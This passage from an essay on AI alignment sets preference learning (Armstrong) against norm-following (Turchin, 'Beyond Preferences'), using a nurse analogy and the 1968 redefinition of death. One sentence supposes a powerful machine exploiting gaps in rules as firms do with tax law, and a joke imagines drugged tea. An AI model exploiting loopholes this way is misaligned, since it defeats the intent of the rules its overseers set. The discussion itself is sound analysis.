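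Turchin also doubted that the partial preferences exist before someone asks about them. If someone asks him to choose between tea and coffee, he may picture a large coffee and a small tea, and the way they ask can change what he pictures. He thought Armstrong had moved the difficulty from values to mental models, and nobody knows how the brain stores those either. Armstrong replied that a person may also have lasting tastes, a general liking for pleasure and views about how to make such choices, which could settle the choice. The experiments on pricing keyboards and gambles suggest that both are partly right.

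### Norms and roles

Turchin would rather not have a machine work out his utility function. He wants it to bring him tea when he asks, without killing his cat or filling the universe with teapots. He thinks that to do this, it needs to follow instructions and obey the norms people have already written down in laws and literature. He also considers this safer than Armstrong's method, which might require a machine to scan brains in great detail before it had learned what people value. Armstrong answered that a utility function would usually give the same result, because people like having their orders followed, though he joked that the tea might be pleasantly drugged.

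*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a person may have values that can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

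A good nurse already works like this. When the smoker arrives at the nursing home after his stroke, she follows rules about consent, fire safety and who may speak for him, rather than trying to calculate what he would want on ideal reflection. Two nurses can follow the same rules even if they disagree about what he really values, or if he has no stable set of values, so this proposal needs much weaker assumptions about individual values than the others do.

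But people's values still matter, because someone has to write the rules and choose between them. Norms can also be terrible, like the laws that protected slavery. A powerful machine that followed rules to the letter might exploit gaps in them, much as companies do with tax law. And rules depend on the same doubtful concepts as values. If a rule forbids killing the patient, the nurse needs to know whether suspending him counts as killing.

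People have had to settle a question like this before. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person whose brain had completely stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then his heart stopped too. Ventilators could keep such a patient's heart beating, and hospital beds began to fill with people whose brains would never recover. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should count these patients as dead, and over the following decades American states changed their laws to allow this. The committee and the states chose how to extend the concept by considering what depended on the answer, including the families' grief and the need for organs, and no discovery about the word "dead" forced their choice.

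Not everyone accepted the choice, and New Jersey still exempts people whose religion rejects it. The process also took many years for one new kind of patient, and a machine that invents new technologies might produce dozens of such cases in a month.
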